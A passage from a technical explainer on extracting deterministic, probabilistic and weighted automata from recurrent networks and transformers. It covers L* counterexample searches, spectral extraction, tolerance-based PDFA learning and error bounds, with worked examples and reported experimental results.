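The string 11 is a counterexample. L* adds 11 and its prefix 1 to the upper part, with the extensions 10, 110 and 111 below. In the single column, the empty string and 1 have the same row, since the network accepts both. But appending a 1 to each gives 1, which the network accepts, and 11, which it rejects. The table is therefore inconsistent, and L* adds the suffix 1 as a second column:

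| Prefix | Part | Entry for empty suffix | Entry for suffix 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | upper | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | upper | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | upper | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | lower | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | lower | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | lower | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | lower | 0 | 0 |

The upper part now has three different rows, and every lower row matches one of them. The rows for the empty string, 1 and 11 are the states A, B and C of the three-state automaton for this language. The second equivalence query finds no error, and L* stops, having classified eleven different strings.

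The number of queries grows only polynomially in n, the number of states in the smallest DFA for the language, k, the number of symbols in the alphabet, and m, the length of the longest counterexample. Prefixes with different rows need different states, so the table never has more than n distinct rows. Each counterexample leads to at least one new distinct row, so L* produces at most n hypotheses. Each repair also produces a new distinct row, which limits the table to n columns and n + m(n − 1) upper prefixes. Including the extensions of these prefixes, the table has at most (k + 1)(n + m(n − 1))n entries, which is 63 in the worked run.

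The length m matters in practice because L* adds every prefix of a counterexample to the table. If the counterexamples are always as short as possible, the number of queries is polynomial in the size of the smallest DFA alone, according to lecture notes from the University of Oxford.

### The query a network cannot answer

Answering a membership query takes one run of the network, but an equivalence query concerns infinitely many strings, so no finite number of runs can settle it. For recurrent networks in general, no algorithm can decide equivalence.

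An imperfect search for counterexamples has to replace the equivalence query, and the quality of the surrogate depends mostly on that search. If the search had missed the string 11 in the worked example, L* would have stopped with an automaton that accepts every string.

### Random sampling

*Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (Mayr and Yovine, 2018) compares the hypothesis with the network on random strings. Any string on which the two disagree is a counterexample, and the hypothesis passes if there are none in the sample. Angluin had already suggested sampling for cases where an exact comparison is impossible.

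The sample has to grow from one test to the next, because every test gives a bad hypothesis another chance to pass by luck. Counting from zero, the i-th test draws

(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + (i + 1) ln 2)

strings. A hypothesis that disagrees with the network with probability ε or more then passes test i with probability at most δ/2^(i+1). Summed over all tests, however many there are, these probabilities come to at most δ. The automaton that finally passes therefore has a disagreement below ε with confidence 1 − δ, under the distribution that supplied the strings. With ε and δ both at 0.0005, the first test takes about 16,600 strings, compared with 15,200 for a single test of a fixed automaton. Every further test adds about 1,390.

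This guarantee covers only runs that finish. If the network's language is not regular, L* may keep producing larger hypotheses that all fail their tests. Mayr and Yovine's version, Bounded-L*, stops when the hypothesis reaches a maximum number of states or when a membership query would exceed a maximum length. It then returns the last hypothesis, even though it has just failed its test.

A failed test still carries information, as Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*, shows. Suppose the last hypothesis disagreed with the network on k of r strings. With confidence 1 − δ, the true probability of disagreement is below

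(ln C(r, k) + ln(1/δ)) / (r − k),

where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k strings out of r. For example, with ε and δ at 0.05, the fifth test draws 130 strings. If 3 of them are disagreements, the formula gives a bound of 12.4%, where a pass would have given 5%. The formula is generous to the worst case. An exact binomial calculation for the same 3 in 130 gives about 6%.

Mayr tried this on an LSTM that had learned its task badly and disagreed with the intended automaton on 43% of test strings. All 20 runs hit the limit of 10 states, but the resulting automata had 11 to 13 because the algorithm checks the limit only after building a hypothesis. The runs produced six different automata because their random samples supplied different counterexamples. Each automaton's measured disagreement with the network was below both the calculated bound and the original target of 5%. So a run that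 stops early can still return a faithful surrogate, even of an inaccurate network. But an analyst should be wary of reading meaning into a surrogate's individual states, since another run may produce a different automaton.

### Searching the hidden states for counterexamples

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018, extended journal version 2022) uses the hidden vectors to look for counterexamples. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav divide the vectors into cells and explore the cells from the start vector, as Omlin and Giles did, but begin with a single cell and split a cell only when the evidence requires it. As they explore, they follow the same strings through the hypothesis, so each vector they reach has a cell, a decision by the network and a state of the hypothesis.

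A *classification conflict* occurs when the network and the hypothesis give different decisions at the current vector. The string that led to that vector is then a counterexample.

A *partitioning conflict* occurs when two strings w₁ and w₂ lead to the same cell but to different states of the hypothesis. L* always proposes a minimal automaton, so some suffix s distinguishes these two states. The researchers run the network on w₁s and w₂s. If its output differs from the hypothesis's on either string, that string is a counterexample. If the outputs agree on both, the network also distinguishes w₁ from w₂, so the cell wrongly groups them together.

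To split the cell, they train a support vector machine to separate the vector that caused the conflict from those that reached the cell earlier. This classifier places its boundary, which can be curved if necessary, as far as possible from the points on either side. Each split adds exactly one cell, and the exploration then restarts. The hypothesis passes when an exploration ends without conflict.

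The bounded version of the two-number network, which keeps b between 0 and 1, illustrates the procedure. Suppose it starts with the correct three-state hypothesis and a single cell. The empty string leads to the vector (0, 0) and state A, while the string 1 leads to (1, 0) and state B. The two vectors share a cell but belong to different states, which is a partitioning conflict. The suffix 1 distinguishes A from B, and the network accepts 1 and rejects 11, as the hypothesis predicts. The cell is therefore split. With one vector on each side, the boundary runs halfway between them, at a = 1/2. Next, 11 leads to (1, 1), which is in the same cell as (1, 0) but belongs to state C, so that cell splits at b = 1/2. Then 110 leads to (0, 1), and the other cell also splits at b = 1/2. The next exploration finds no conflict. The three conflicts have produced the same four cells as the 2 × 2 grid, without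 requiring a grid to be chosen in advance.

The result still doesn't prove the hypothesis right, because the search compares it with the partitioned network, and both are approximations that can share an error. In the slightly misweighted version of this network, the search would reach the same four cells and accept the same hypothesis, so it would miss the wrongly rejected string 1010101010, as the grid did.

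Random sampling could do better here. If test strings have a random length from 0 to 10 and random symbols, only this one string exposes the error, and it comes up about once in 11,300 draws. A test with 16,600 strings would include it about three times in four. If it didn't, the PAC guarantee would still hold, because the error's probability is well below ε.

A more common problem is that the coarse initial partition can let a wrong automaton pass. With one cell and the one-state hypothesis from the worked run, both symbols lead back to the only cell, so no conflict arises. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav therefore check a few extra strings before accepting any hypothesis, either one known accepted and one known rejected string or 100 short random ones. They also make the first split large, dividing the space along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting vectors differ most, which allows up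 to 1,024 cells. Without these precautions, most extractions stopped at about two states, and average fidelity was between 54% and 75%.

L* uses only counterexamples that have been checked against the network, so every separate state of the final automaton is based on concrete inputs that the network treats differently. The network's behaviour is therefore at least as complicated as the automaton. Extraction with a grid doesn't guarantee this, because it can produce superfluous states that survive minimization.

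### Sizes, times and fidelity

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav trained one GRU network with 50 hidden units on each of the seven Tomita grammars and recovered every grammar in under a second. They then generated 30 random DFAs with 5 or 10 states over alphabets of 3 or 5 letters and trained six two-layer networks on each, for a total of 180 LSTMs and GRUs. They stopped each extraction after 30 seconds. In every setting where the networks scored 100% on their test sets, the extracted automata agreed with them on all the strings tried, including 1,000 random strings of length 1,000.

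The hardest setting had 10-state target automata over 3 letters. The averages for the LSTMs, with the same networks given to two older methods, were:

| Method | Hidden size | Time (s) | States | Fidelity on strings of length 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L* with refinement | 50 | 31 | 68 | 88% |
| L* with refinement | 100 | 21 | 23 | 99% |
| L* with refinement | 500 | 16 | 10 | 100% |
| k-means | 50 | 53 | 6 | 65% |
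| k-means | 100 | 63 | 12 | 75% |
| k-means | 500 | 251 | 12 | 89% |
| Grid, two intervals per dimension | 50 | 435 | 77,538 | 97%, on the 44% of strings covered |
| Grid, two intervals per dimension | 100 | 501 | 83,402 | 100%, on the 32% covered |
| Grid, two intervals per dimension | 500 | 503 | 64,720 | no strings covered |

Grid-based extraction ran out of time before it found all the transitions, so its automata could not process many of the strings. On GRUs trained on the 5-state targets, k-means did about as well as L*.

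L* extracted automata most easily from the largest networks, probably because they had learned their languages. Test accuracy was 91% at hidden size 50, 99% at 100 and 100% at 500. If a network has learned a 10-state language perfectly, a 10-state surrogate is enough. Irregular errors make the surrogate larger because it needs a state for every distinction they create, and these errors account for most of the 68 states in the first row.

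The effect of such mistakes is clearer on networks that had learned 10-state languages over 10 letters to an accuracy of only 74% to 79%, where the extraction never finished. For LSTMs of hidden size 50, raising the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds increased the average automaton from 116 states to 810 but raised fidelity only from 85% to 90%. The time went into filling in L*'s table, and in every 1,000-second run at least one hypothesis took more than 314 seconds to build. Equivalence queries, which search for counterexamples, took less than 1.5 seconds on average.

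### Errors behind perfect test scores

Some networks with perfect scores also produced large automata. One LSTM was trained to recognize simple email addresses, which had to start with a letter, contain an @ and end in .com, .net or a country version of .co. It classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the search found that it accepted 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, none of which contains an @.

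The automaton for this network failed as a surrogate. After 178 seconds, L* produced a hypothesis with 134 states, whose agreement with the network on the training strings was close to chance. However, the extraction had exposed a fault in its first few seconds that 42,000 labeled strings had not revealed.

The second case was a GRU trained on balanced brackets, with letters allowed in between. It classified all of the roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. No DFA recognizes this language. At first, L* produced automata that were correct to increasing nesting depths, and each counterexample was a balanced string one level deeper than the last. The next-to-last counterexample was an unbalanced string that the network accepted, and the automaton built from it no longer matched balanced brackets to any depth. The network had overfitted to the deeply nested examples in its training data.

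Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, report a case in which the surrogate suggests what the networks learned instead of the target language. Their networks for the fifth Tomita grammar, which requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, had an accuracy of 83%, and only half the strings they accepted belonged to the language. The extracted four-state automata matched the networks on every string up to length 15. A network that accepted every string of even length would get exactly these scores, so the networks had apparently learned to check little more than length. That rule needs only two states, so the four-state automata must depart from it on some strings.

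Wickramasinghe and colleagues also simplified the refinement step. They split a cell with a flat boundary halfway between two conflicting vectors, which needs no training. On 27 regular languages, with a 10-second limit, their automata agreed completely with 25 of the LSTMs and 23 of the GRUs. For the language of strings without consecutive 1s, they recovered the three-state automaton from both kinds of network. The LSTM extraction took 0.66 seconds, while the version with support vector machines ran to the 10-second limit. Most of the extra time was spent searching for further counterexamples, since the last change to the cells or the hypothesis came after 0.16 and 0.21 seconds, respectively.

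### Comparing the searches

Hidden vectors are more useful when informative strings are rare. They hardly matter for the Tomita grammars. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav found that L* with random sampling alone, using up to 1,000 strings per query, recovered all seven grammars in about 10 seconds each. For three of the grammars, even their own method's first counterexample came from the extra random strings.

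On balanced brackets, sampling did much worse. The alphabet has 28 symbols, so ((())), the shortest string with three levels, is one of 482 million strings of length six. In 400 seconds, uniform sampling reached a nesting depth of 2 on the GRU and 3 on the LSTM, and the automata agreed with the networks on 87% and 94% of the training strings. The search through hidden states reached a depth of 8 on both, with 99.98% agreement. Its counterexamples were also short and free of irrelevant letters, which keeps the observation table small.

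A better sampling distribution helps only partly. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav trained a GRU to predict the next symbol of strings with three types of bracket. They counted a string as accepted if the network gave each symbol, and then the end of the string, a probability of at least 0.01. Strings sampled from the network's own predictions are mostly well nested, so finding the first counterexample took less than a second. But it was 57 symbols long, and L* could not build another hypothesis from it within the 400-second limit. When samples were limited to 10 symbols, L* built 23 hypotheses, the last of which wrongly accepted ]]]}. Searching through hidden states instead produced counterexamples that introduced new nestings one at a time, and L* reached a 24th hypothesis without such errors after 128 seconds.

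A third option is to use the hypothesis to choose the tests. In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues combine L* with model-guided conformance testing, a technique from software testing that needs no access to hidden vectors. In its systematic form, each test string consists of a prefix that leads to a chosen state of the hypothesis, a short middle part, and a suffix that distinguishes between the hypothesis's states. In *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, Muškardin (2024) applies the approach to networks trained on the Tomita grammars and on balanced brackets.

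The bracket example shows why guidance can make up for not seeing the hidden vectors. A hypothesis that is correct to depth 2 has four states, including one for strings already certain to be rejected. The empty suffix, `)` and `))` distinguish these states. Combining one prefix per state with every two-symbol middle part and each suffix takes 4 × 784 × 3 = 9,408 tests. One of them joins the prefix `((`, the middle part `()` and the suffix `))` into `((()))`, which uniform sampling would almost never draw.

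Systematic tests of this kind can prove equality if the network behaves like a DFA with at most d more states than the hypothesis. In that case, it is enough to try all middle parts of up to d + 1 symbols. But with 28 symbols and d = 5, there are about 482 million middle parts of length six alone for every state. The condition is also hard to justify, since a trained network has no known limit on its number of states.

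The choice of learner affects how many counterexamples the search has to find. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) compare L* with the Kearns–Vazirani algorithm, which stores distinguishing suffixes in a tree instead of a table. L* explores more systematically between equivalence queries, so it needs fewer of them and depends less on the tests. The Kearns–Vazirani algorithm needs n rounds for an automaton with n states, but it produces intermediate hypotheses often, which makes it easy to stop early when the network's behaviour is not regular.

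Counterexample searches that need only the network's decisions can be used more widely than those that inspect hidden vectors. They also work on transformers, and a variant can learn OBDDs. Mayr, Yovine and Visca combine sampling with a specification in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*. Random sampling is the only one of these searches that gives a probability bound when it finds no counterexample. An analyst can combine the methods' advantages by using hidden vectors or guided tests to find counterexamples, then testing the finished automaton on a fresh random sample to obtain the bound.

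Learning a large automaton takes a lot of computation, whatever search method is used. Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026), in *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, still identify querying as the bottleneck of this kind of learning. A language that is simple to describe can still need many states. Wickramasinghe and colleagues tried 27 languages, including the set of binary strings whose fifth symbol from the end is 1. The smallest DFA for this language has 32 states, because it must track the last five symbols. Their LSTM had learned the language to 99% accuracy, but the automaton extracted by the end of the 10-second limit had 28 states and agreed with the network on only 68% of strings.

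## Weighted automata for networks that output probabilities

Most recurrent networks in practical use are language models. After each symbol, they output a probability for every possible next symbol, including an end-of-string marker. Multiplying the probabilities of a string's symbols and its end marker gives the probability of the whole string. A DFA can only accept or reject a string, so it cannot represent these probabilities. The 2018 bracket experiment accepted a string if each of its symbols had a probability of at least 0.01, but the resulting DFA does not distinguish a probability of 0.02 from one of 0.99. A Moore machine could store a next-symbol distribution in each state, but a trained network can produce a slightly different distribution after every prefix, and matching it exactly would then take infinitely many states.

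### Matrices in place of transitions

A weighted automaton with n states consists of an initial row vector α with n entries, an n × n matrix M(σ) for each symbol σ, and a final column vector β. The weight of a string x₁x₂…xₖ is

f(x₁x₂…xₖ) = α M(x₁) M(x₂) … M(xₖ) β.

The entry of M(σ) in row i and column j is the weight of moving from state i to state j on σ. A DFA is the special case in which α and every row of every matrix each have a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, and β marks the accepting states.

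Eyraud and Ayache (2020), in *Distillation of Weighted Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks using a Spectral Approach*, give an example with two states:

| State | Initial weight | a, to state 1 | a, to state 2 | b, to state 1 | b, to state 2 | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The calculation of the weight of ab starts with (1, 0). Multiplying by M(a) gives (1/2, 1/6), and multiplying that by M(b) gives (1/24, 5/24). Multiplying by the final vector gives 5/24 × 1/4 = 5/96, or about 5.2%. In each row the transition and final weights add up to 1, so the weights of all strings form a probability distribution.

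The running vector, called the configuration, corresponds to the network's hidden state. It can take infinitely many values, but it changes only by matrix multiplication, which makes exact answers possible. For example, the total probability of the infinitely many strings that contain no b is α(I − M(a))⁻¹β, where I is the identity matrix. Here it is exactly 1/9. Efficient algorithms can also decide whether two weighted automata compute the same function, while no algorithm can do this in general for a weighted automaton and a recurrent network.

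### The Hankel matrix

The Hankel matrix of a function on strings has a row for every prefix p and a column for every suffix s, and the entry in row p and column s is the function's value on the string ps. The observation table of L* is a finite block of such a matrix. A weighted automaton can compute the function if and only if this matrix has finite rank, a theorem from the 1970s that *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2020) credits to Carlyle and Paz and to Fliess. The rank is then the smallest number of states that suffices.

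One direction follows from the formula, because the entry for p and s is the configuration after p multiplied by a column vector that depends only on s. With n states, every row is therefore a linear combination of the same n rows, so the rank is at most n. For a weighted automaton, one counts only the linearly independent rows, which can be far fewer than the distinct rows counted for a DFA.

*Learning Weighted Automata over Principal Ideal Domains* (2019) uses a function that gives a string of j a's the weight 2ʲ − 1. These weights are all different, so a deterministic machine with one label per state would need infinitely many states. Two are enough for a weighted automaton, because every later row is a combination of the rows for the empty string (0, 1, 3, …) and a (1, 3, 7, …). For example, the row for aa (3, 7, 15, …) is three times the row for a minus twice the row for the empty string.

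### Spectral extraction

The proof of the theorem also shows how to construct the automaton. Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, turned the construction into an extraction method that needs only the network's outputs:

1. Sample strings, and collect their prefixes and suffixes until there are enough of each.
2. Query the network to fill a block H with its values on every prefix–suffix combination. For each symbol σ, fill a second block H(σ) with the values on prefix, σ and suffix.
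3. Apply a singular value decomposition to H. This writes H as a sum of rank-one matrices, each scaled by a singular value, in decreasing order. Keep the first r terms and write their sum as a product PS, where P has r columns and S has r rows.
4. Compute α = hS⁺, β = P⁺h′ and M(σ) = P⁺H(σ)S⁺. Here h is the row of H for the empty prefix, h′ is the column for the empty suffix, and ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which generalizes the inverse to matrices that are not square.

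For the function 2ʲ − 1, take the empty string and a as both prefixes and suffixes. Then H has rows (0, 1) and (1, 3), and H(a) has rows (1, 3) and (3, 7). If we keep both singular values, we can set P = H and let S be the identity. The formulas give α = (0, 1), β = (1, 0) and an M(a) with rows (0, −2) and (1, 3). The longest string queried was aaa, but the automaton also gives the correct weight for every longer string, such as 15 for aaaa.

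This works because the block has the same rank as the infinite matrix. For a trained network, that rank is unknown and may be infinite, so the analyst chooses r and the result is an approximation.

### What the discarded singular values bound

Truncation gives the rank-r matrix closest to H, and no entry changes by more than the first discarded singular value. This bound applies only to the truncated block, so it does not bound the automaton's error.

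The two singular values in the example are 3.30 and 0.30. If we discard the second, no entry of H changes by more than 0.28. But the one-state automaton from step 4 assigns weights 0.28, 0.69 and 1.69 to the empty string, a and aa, whose correct weights are 0, 1 and 3. For a string of ten a's, it gives about 2,350 instead of 1,023. The algorithm computes M(a) from the block H(a), so the automaton's weights need not match the truncated H.

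For strings over a single symbol, a theorem of Adamyan, Arov and Krein (AAK) closes this gap if the infinite Hankel matrix is bounded. The matrix then has a best rank-r approximation that is itself a Hankel matrix, with an error equal to the first discarded singular value. An automaton with r states computes this approximation, so its error on any string is at most that singular value. *Towards an AAK Theory Approach to Approximate Minimization in the Multi-Letter Case* (2022) is about extending this approach to larger alphabets.

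Even an optimal bound of this kind limits only the absolute error. An error of 0.001 is small for a string with probability 0.2, but it is a million times the true value for a string with probability 10⁻⁹.

### How close the extracted automata come

Ayache and colleagues trained GRU networks on 48 synthetic data sets from PAutomaC, a competition in learning probabilistic automata. They compared the next-symbol predictions of each network and its extracted automaton using a ranking score called NDCG₅. The score adds up the network's probabilities for the automaton's five top-ranked symbols, giving less weight to lower-ranked symbols, and divides by the same sum for the network's own top five, so a perfect score is 1. On the competition's test strings, the score was above 0.9 for 28 of the 47 problems listed, and the lowest was 0.44. These scores are somewhat optimistic because each is the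 best over all the ranks and block sizes tried, selected on the same strings.

They also compared perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts whole strings. The automata's perplexity was close to the networks' on all but two problems. On problem 34 the perplexities differed by only 0.1%, but the ranking score was just 0.57, and the automaton gave 41% of the test strings negative weights, which cannot be probabilities. Spectral extraction does not prevent such weights. The researchers replaced them with 10⁻³⁰ before computing perplexity. Their formula also weights each string by its probability, so errors on unlikely strings barely affect the result.

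Eyraud and Ayache extended the tests to 62 data sets, including 14 from SPiCe, a sequence prediction competition with data from language, software and biology. They mainly measured how often the automaton and the network disagreed on the most likely next symbol. On the PAutomaC problems, disagreement averaged 34% when they built the blocks from uniformly random strings and 26% when they sampled the strings from the network itself. Larger blocks usually helped, as did more states up to a point, beyond which the automata often became worse.

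The best automata had about 175 states on average. With 20 symbols, an automaton of that size has about 600,000 parameters, compared with two million in the networks' recurrent layers alone. In nearly every case, the singular values fell steeply and then stayed close to zero. On the PAutomaC problems, the number of large singular values was close to the number of states in the machine that generated the data. Eyraud and Ayache conclude that the trained networks behave almost like finite-state machines, even on data that no such machine produced.

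That conclusion holds for most of the probability, but may not hold for long strings. For example, a distribution can give the string of n a's followed by n b's probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, and every other string probability 0. Its Hankel matrix has infinite rank, because the rows for ab, aab, aaab and so on are each nonzero in a different single column. But an automaton with 21 states reproduces the distribution exactly up to n = 10, and the strings it misses have a total probability of 1/2,048. The singular values therefore fall quickly even though no finite automaton reproduces the whole distribution.

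### Regression and exact learning

L* also has a weighted version, in which the table is closed if every new row is a linear combination of existing rows. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2019) applied it to networks that output one number per string. Because these outputs are noisy, very few rows are exact combinations of others, so the algorithm ignores singular values below a threshold. If the threshold is too high, the algorithm also ignores real counterexamples, so it lowers the threshold whenever the same counterexample recurs.

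The search for counterexamples uses a regression that predicts the automaton's configuration from the network's hidden vector. This regression replaces the partition into cells used in DFA extraction. The search begins with the empty string and tries the most promising candidates first. A string is a counterexample if the automaton's and network's outputs on it differ by more than a set tolerance. Otherwise, the search moves on to the string's one-symbol extensions, unless it has already visited enough strings with similar configurations. The extracted automata ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks. On a weighted version of balanced brackets, which no weighted automaton can represent, they were accurate up to a limited nesting depth.

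Other learners assume that the target is a weighted automaton and recover it exactly. *An L* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages* (2024) does this for deterministic targets, given an oracle that answers equivalence queries correctly. In *SMT-Based Active Learning of Weighted Automata*, Ferreira, Batz and Silva (2026) replace the table with an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. They treat the weights of an n-state automaton as unknowns and write equations for the strings observed so far. They increase n only when the solver proves that no solution exists, so if the algorithm finishes, its automaton has the fewest states possible. An earlier table-based algorithm produced automata up to ten times as large.

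Within two hours per run, the solver found automata with up to eight states for yes-no weights and up to six for weights that represent costs or capacities. The targets were known automata, not networks. Ferreira and colleagues leave probabilities to future work because probabilities require nonlinear arithmetic over the real numbers. Noise would also be an obstacle, because exact equations for a network's outputs generally have no solution with few states.

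### Why a tolerance does not define states

Automata from spectral extraction are hard to read because many states carry weight at once and some weights are negative. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, instead extract a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA). A PDFA is in one state at a time, and each state has its own next-symbol distribution. They fill the L* table with the probability of a string's last symbol given the symbols before it, because the probabilities of whole strings would all be close to zero for long strings and would look alike. Two rows match if no pair of corresponding entries differs by more than a tolerance t, usually 0.1.

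Matching in this sense is not an equivalence relation. Suppose the next symbol is a with probability 0.50 after one prefix, 0.58 after a second and 0.66 after a third. With t = 0.1, the second prefix matches both of the others, but they do not match each other. The Myhill–Nerode theorem uses equivalence classes of prefixes as states, but matching does not divide prefixes into such classes, so the second prefix could share a state with either of the others.

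The algorithm therefore has to choose a grouping in which all rows in a group match one another and, on any symbol, lead to the same group. It first splits groups whose members lead to different groups, then splits any group whose members do not all match. The second step can separate rows that members of one group lead to, so the algorithm repeats the first step. The rows in each group still match after this repetition, because splitting a group of matching rows leaves smaller groups of matching rows.

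Rounding the probabilities restores an equivalence relation. Mayr, Yovine and colleagues assign each distribution to one of finitely many classes and merge states by a congruence, an equivalence that still holds when the same symbol is added to both strings. *PDFA Distillation with Error Bound Guarantees* (Baumgartner and Verwer, 2024) summarizes their papers of 2022 and 2023. Rounding can separate nearly equal probabilities that fall on either side of a boundary. With intervals of width 0.1, probabilities of 0.399 and 0.401 are in different classes, while 0.301 and 0.399 share one. Weiss and colleagues had considered rounding but preferred a tolerance for this reason.

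### Where deterministic extraction succeeds

Weiss and colleagues compared their method with spectral extraction and with n-grams, which predict the next symbol from the previous n − 1 using counts from sampled strings. The figures show how often each surrogate disagreed with the network, an LSTM, on the most likely next symbol:

| Training data | Symbols | L* with tolerance | Spectral | n-gram |
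|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle of nine states | 2 | 0% (9 states) | 0% | 12.9% |
| Parity of 0s and of 1s | 2 | 0% (4 states) | 0% | 18.9% |
| SPiCe 2, synthetic | 10 | 8.0% (962 states) | 26.3% | 27.8% |
| SPiCe 4, English verbs by letter | 33 | 30.1% (4,999 states) | 45.3% | 9.9% |
| SPiCe 6 | 60 | 59.3% (5,000 states) | 70.5% | 28.5% |

The first two languages depend on the whole history, which an n-gram cannot track. On the last two, n-grams did far better. An n-gram is itself a PDFA, with a state for each window of recent symbols, so determinism does not explain why the extraction did worse. The best n-gram for the English verbs had 186,601 table entries, while the L* table was limited to 5,000 prefixes. In most of the SPiCe runs, the algorithm reached its limits before any hypothesis passed a test. In that case, the automaton is guaranteed to agree with the network to within t only after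 the prefixes in the table.

The choice of t can matter more than the search. On SPiCe 1, with t = 0.1, the algorithm accepted a one-state automaton that disagreed with the network 37.6% of the time. With t = 0.05 and no cut-off for rare strings, it found 152 states and disagreement fell to 9.3%. The one-state automaton still had a ranking score of 0.89, even though it predicts the same distribution whatever came before. Scores of around 0.9, which are common for spectral extraction, are therefore weak evidence that a surrogate has captured a network's memory.

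### Small errors over long strings

Even if each next-symbol probability in the surrogate is within t of the network's, the probabilities of whole strings can differ by a large factor. Suppose the network gives a and b probability 0.5 each at every step, and the surrogate gives a 0.55. The surrogate's probability for a string of ten a's is then 2.6 times the network's, and for 100 a's it is almost 14,000 times the network's. The error at a single step can be proportionally larger for rare symbols. With t = 0.1, a symbol with probability 0.01 in the network can have probability 0.11 in the surrogate, which is 11 times as high.

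The surrogate can also be wrong about the probability of a set of strings. Over 1,000 symbols, the probability of more than 525 a's is about 5% for this network and 94% for the surrogate. The two probabilities of an event in the first n symbols differ by at most n times the largest difference in a single step. With a difference of 0.05 per step, this bound reaches 1 at 20 symbols and is useless from then on.

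Baumgartner and Verwer instead bound the error on whole strings. Their algorithm builds a tree of queried prefixes and merges two states only if the automaton's probability for every string in the tree stays within μ of the network's. They tested it on networks that model computer logs and network traffic, mostly in windows of ten symbols. For the traffic data, tightening μ from 0.001 to 10⁻¹⁰ increased the automaton from 14 states to 3,644 but reduced the largest error on the test strings only from 0.0004 to 0.00014, which is over a million times the stricter bound. The guarantee covers only the strings in the tree, and the test strings included others. In a large automaton for supercomputer logs, the probabilities were accurate for the first seven repetitions of a log entry, but one wrong merge made them several orders of magnitude too low after that.

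A bound on whole strings can also be too easy to meet. For logs from the Hadoop file system, a one-state automaton satisfied the bound μ = 10⁻⁵, with a largest test error of about 10⁻⁶. But the network detected anomalous logs with an AUC of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, and the automaton scored only 0.40. When nearly every string has a tiny probability, a surrogate can be within 10⁻⁵ of the network on every string and still fail at the task the network was useful for. With μ = 10⁻⁷, the automaton had 14 states and an AUC of 0.92.

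### Rare words and large vocabularies

Natural-language tasks involve vocabularies of thousands of words, many of them rare. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) developed the extraction method in *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* for these tasks because they found earlier approaches limited in either scalability or precision.

Spectral extraction needs a block of entries for every symbol, in addition to the basic Hankel block. With 1,000 prefixes, 1,000 suffixes and 20 symbols, the blocks contain 21 million entries. Eyraud and Ayache left out a SPiCe problem with 6,722 symbols because of the computing time. Blocks of the same size would have required 6.7 billion entries for that problem. On the SPiCe problems they kept, only 3 of 14 runs finished with 3,000 prefixes and suffixes. The entries in a rare symbol's block are also all tiny, so small errors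 in the network's outputs can dominate the matrix computed for that symbol.

In the PDFA method, the cut-offs that keep the table manageable remove rare words directly. Weiss and colleagues usually add a prefix only if its last symbol has a probability of at least 0.01, so at most 100 words can qualify after any prefix, however large the vocabulary. The tolerance hides more, because if two contexts differ only in words with probabilities below 0.1 in both, their next-word distributions match at t = 0.1, even if the contexts share no likely continuation.

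## Extraction from transformers and language-model agents

Most current language models are transformers. At each position, a transformer's attention mechanism takes a weighted average of information from all the earlier positions, rather than updating a hidden vector passed from one symbol to the next. Methods that group hidden vectors therefore have no obvious vectors to group. L* can still run because it needs only the network's decisions, but the search for counterexamples can no longer use the hidden state that guided it in recurrent networks.

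There is an automaton to extract from a transformer, at least if the transformer stores each number with a fixed number of bits. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, prove this for a simplified transformer whose positions each attend to exactly one other. They also prove that the automaton can be enormous. Their transformers can count to 2^(2^N) while growing only polynomially in N, and an automaton needs a separate state for each count. At N = 6, that is about 1.8 × 10^19 states. These are worst cases, and a trained network may be far simpler.

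One response is to choose a surrogate that works more like a transformer. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Bakalova, 2026) describes rewriting trained transformers as short programs in a language whose operations imitate the transformer's own. So far this works for small models on simple tasks. Two groups in 2024 instead kept the finite automaton and looked for something to replace the state that transformers lack.

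### A recurrent stand-in

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, train a recurrent network to imitate a transformer and then extract a DFA from that network using L* with adaptive partitioning. Their transformers are small versions of BERT, which reads a whole string and summarizes it in the vector of a special classification token. The recurrent network learns to match the transformer's outputs and to end each string with a hidden vector close to that summary. It also reuses the transformer's final classification layer.

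Matching the summary vectors improves the DFA's fidelity to the transformer, for example from 51% to 76% on the sixth Tomita grammar. Where the transformer had learned its language perfectly, as with Tomita grammars 1, 2, 4 and 7 and binary multiples of 2 and 4, the DFA agreed with it on every test string.

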